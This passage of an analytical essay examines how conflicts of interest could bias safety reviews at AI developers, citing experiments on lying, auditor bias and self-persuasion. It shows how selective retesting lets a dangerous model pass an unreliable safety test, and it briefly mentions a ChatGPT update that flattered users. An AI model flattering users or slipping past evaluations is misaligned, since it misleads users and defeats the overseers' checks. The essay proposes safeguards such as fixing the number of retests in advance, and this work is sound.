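Most of these sums are tiny compared with the value of an engineer's shares. *High stakes*, a large online experiment, found that cheating hardly changed when the stakes rose 500-fold, though 500 times a very small payment can still be modest. People who resisted the larger temptation then gave a smaller share of their earnings to charity, as if they felt they had already done a good deed. These results are weak evidence of how companies behave.

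The best test of large sums comes from Bangladesh, where Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim (*Large Stakes and Little Honesty?*, 2017) had villagers play a sender–receiver game in which a lie could earn them several months' income. More people lied when the stakes were very large, which supports the critics, but almost half of the senders still told the truth.

Relative to income, those stakes are fairly close to what an employee of an AI developer might face in a single decision. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and owns $10 million of shares. A delay that cuts the share price by 3% costs the engineer $300,000, or nine months' pay. An executive with $1 billion of shares would lose $30 million, and nobody has run an experiment with sums that large.

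### Valuing a company for one side

A reviewer can be honest and still reach the conclusion that suits the company, so lying is probably not the main danger in a safety review.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had good reason to be on their guard, since they had all recently come from the collapsed Arthur Andersen and their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. Age and experience made no difference.

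A second experiment used 112 members of the public, half of whom acted as agents for the buyer or seller of an invented company. After advising their client, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The client never saw the estimate, so an agent had nothing to gain by slanting it. Yet the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

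The agents knew they might be biased but underestimated by how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for a bonus that the client could award afterwards, much as an auditor hopes to keep a client. Each combination of role and pay had only nine or ten agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee and the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million.

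If this is right, taking shares away from a safety team would remove less bias than hoped, because its members would still work for one side. The result also counts somewhat against the second part of the critics' argument, because the agents' bias came from their role and didn't clearly grow with the money. Such bias should therefore affect minor releases as well as major ones.

Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues ran two experiments with 331 participants for *Are Business Valuators Biased?* and found that a client's interests can affect business valuations too. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed the term *moral seduction* for the way professionals can become compromised without realising it.

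### How a profitable model comes to look safe

Moore and colleagues suggest two ways this happens. People who have argued for one side can remember its arguments more easily when they later try to be neutral. They also prefer to believe what they have said in public, because otherwise they would have to think of themselves as hypocrites. A safety researcher who has spent a month telling customers how well the filters work may then find it hard to judge the filters as a stranger would.

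The point at which people learn of an incentive also matters. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client, and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned of the commission before they looked at the investments, and others only after they had formed a view. Those who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that paid the commission. Both groups had the same incentive, but advisers who already preferred the other investment could earn the commission only by knowingly going against their own view, whereas those who knew from the start could let the commission influence their view as they formed it.

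In a safety review, much of this could happen through decisions about which results to question. Suppose a dangerous model passes a somewhat unreliable test 30% of the time. The team accepts every pass, but it investigates each failure, finds a plausible fault, such as a confusing question, and runs the test again. Each repeat is easy to defend and nobody has to lie, but the model's chance of passing rises to 51% if the team allows one repeat and 66% if it allows two.

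More money could make this worse even if the reviewers' bias stays the same. The company's best engineers will look for a fault in the test when a failure costs $400 million, while a failure that delays a minor product may get little attention. But greater danger could also make the team more suspicious of good results. If the team repeated every test the model passed and required two passes in a row, the dangerous model would get through only 9% of the time. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger at AI developers.

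An internal check can therefore fail without anyone overruling it. The ChatGPT update that flattered users may be a partial example, because OpenAI's staff trusted encouraging figures over their testers' vague doubts. Ambiguous evidence, such as Anthropic's biology results, leaves the most room for wishful thinking.

Heavier penalties may not help much. Moore and colleagues point out that people can't correct a bias they don't know they have, and that punishment is distant and uncertain while the client is close at hand. A fine may deter a reviewer from lying about a test, but one who sincerely believes the test was faulty won't expect to be fined.

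A developer could instead decide before testing how many repeats to allow, and ask reviewers to write down their conclusions before they learn the launch date or expected revenue. That would be hard to arrange inside a company where everyone knows a share sale is coming. It should be easier with outside evaluators, though giving them the same access as employees may lead them to see things as employees do.

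### From one person's choice to a board's

The experiments on judgment probably apply fairly well to safety teams, whose reviewers also work for one side, have to interpret unclear evidence and seldom find out soon whether they were right. The experiments on honesty apply less well, partly because the finder of a wallet could read the owner's name, while the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people the reviewers couldn't identify. Any one release would also probably harm nobody. These differences may weaken the concern for others that made people return the wallets.

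Most of the subjects also decided alone. Suppose each member of a five-person committee has a 45% chance of refusing to approve a dangerous but lucrative model, roughly the share of senders in Bangladesh who were honest. If the members decide independently, the committee stops the release 95% of the time when any one member can block it, but only 41% of the time when blocking it takes a majority.

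Real committee members influence each other, so neither figure is realistic. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people could cheat together, finds that group members affect each other's behaviour over time. In Le Maux and colleagues' game, some players learned after each round how many others in their group had been honest. Those who had underestimated the number of liars then lied more, and those who had overestimated it lied less. Similarly, a reviewer may find it easier to raise a doubt after discovering that colleagues privately share it, so collecting each member's opinion in writing before the committee meets could help.

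None of these experiments lets participants threaten to leave. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do so in 2023, which gave the directors a reason to give way on Altman without deceiving themselves about him. An experimenter could study this pressure by having one player judge whether a profitable project is safe, and letting the others leave with most of the group's earnings if that player says no. Varying the earnings and the possible harm separately would show which has more influence on the player's decision.
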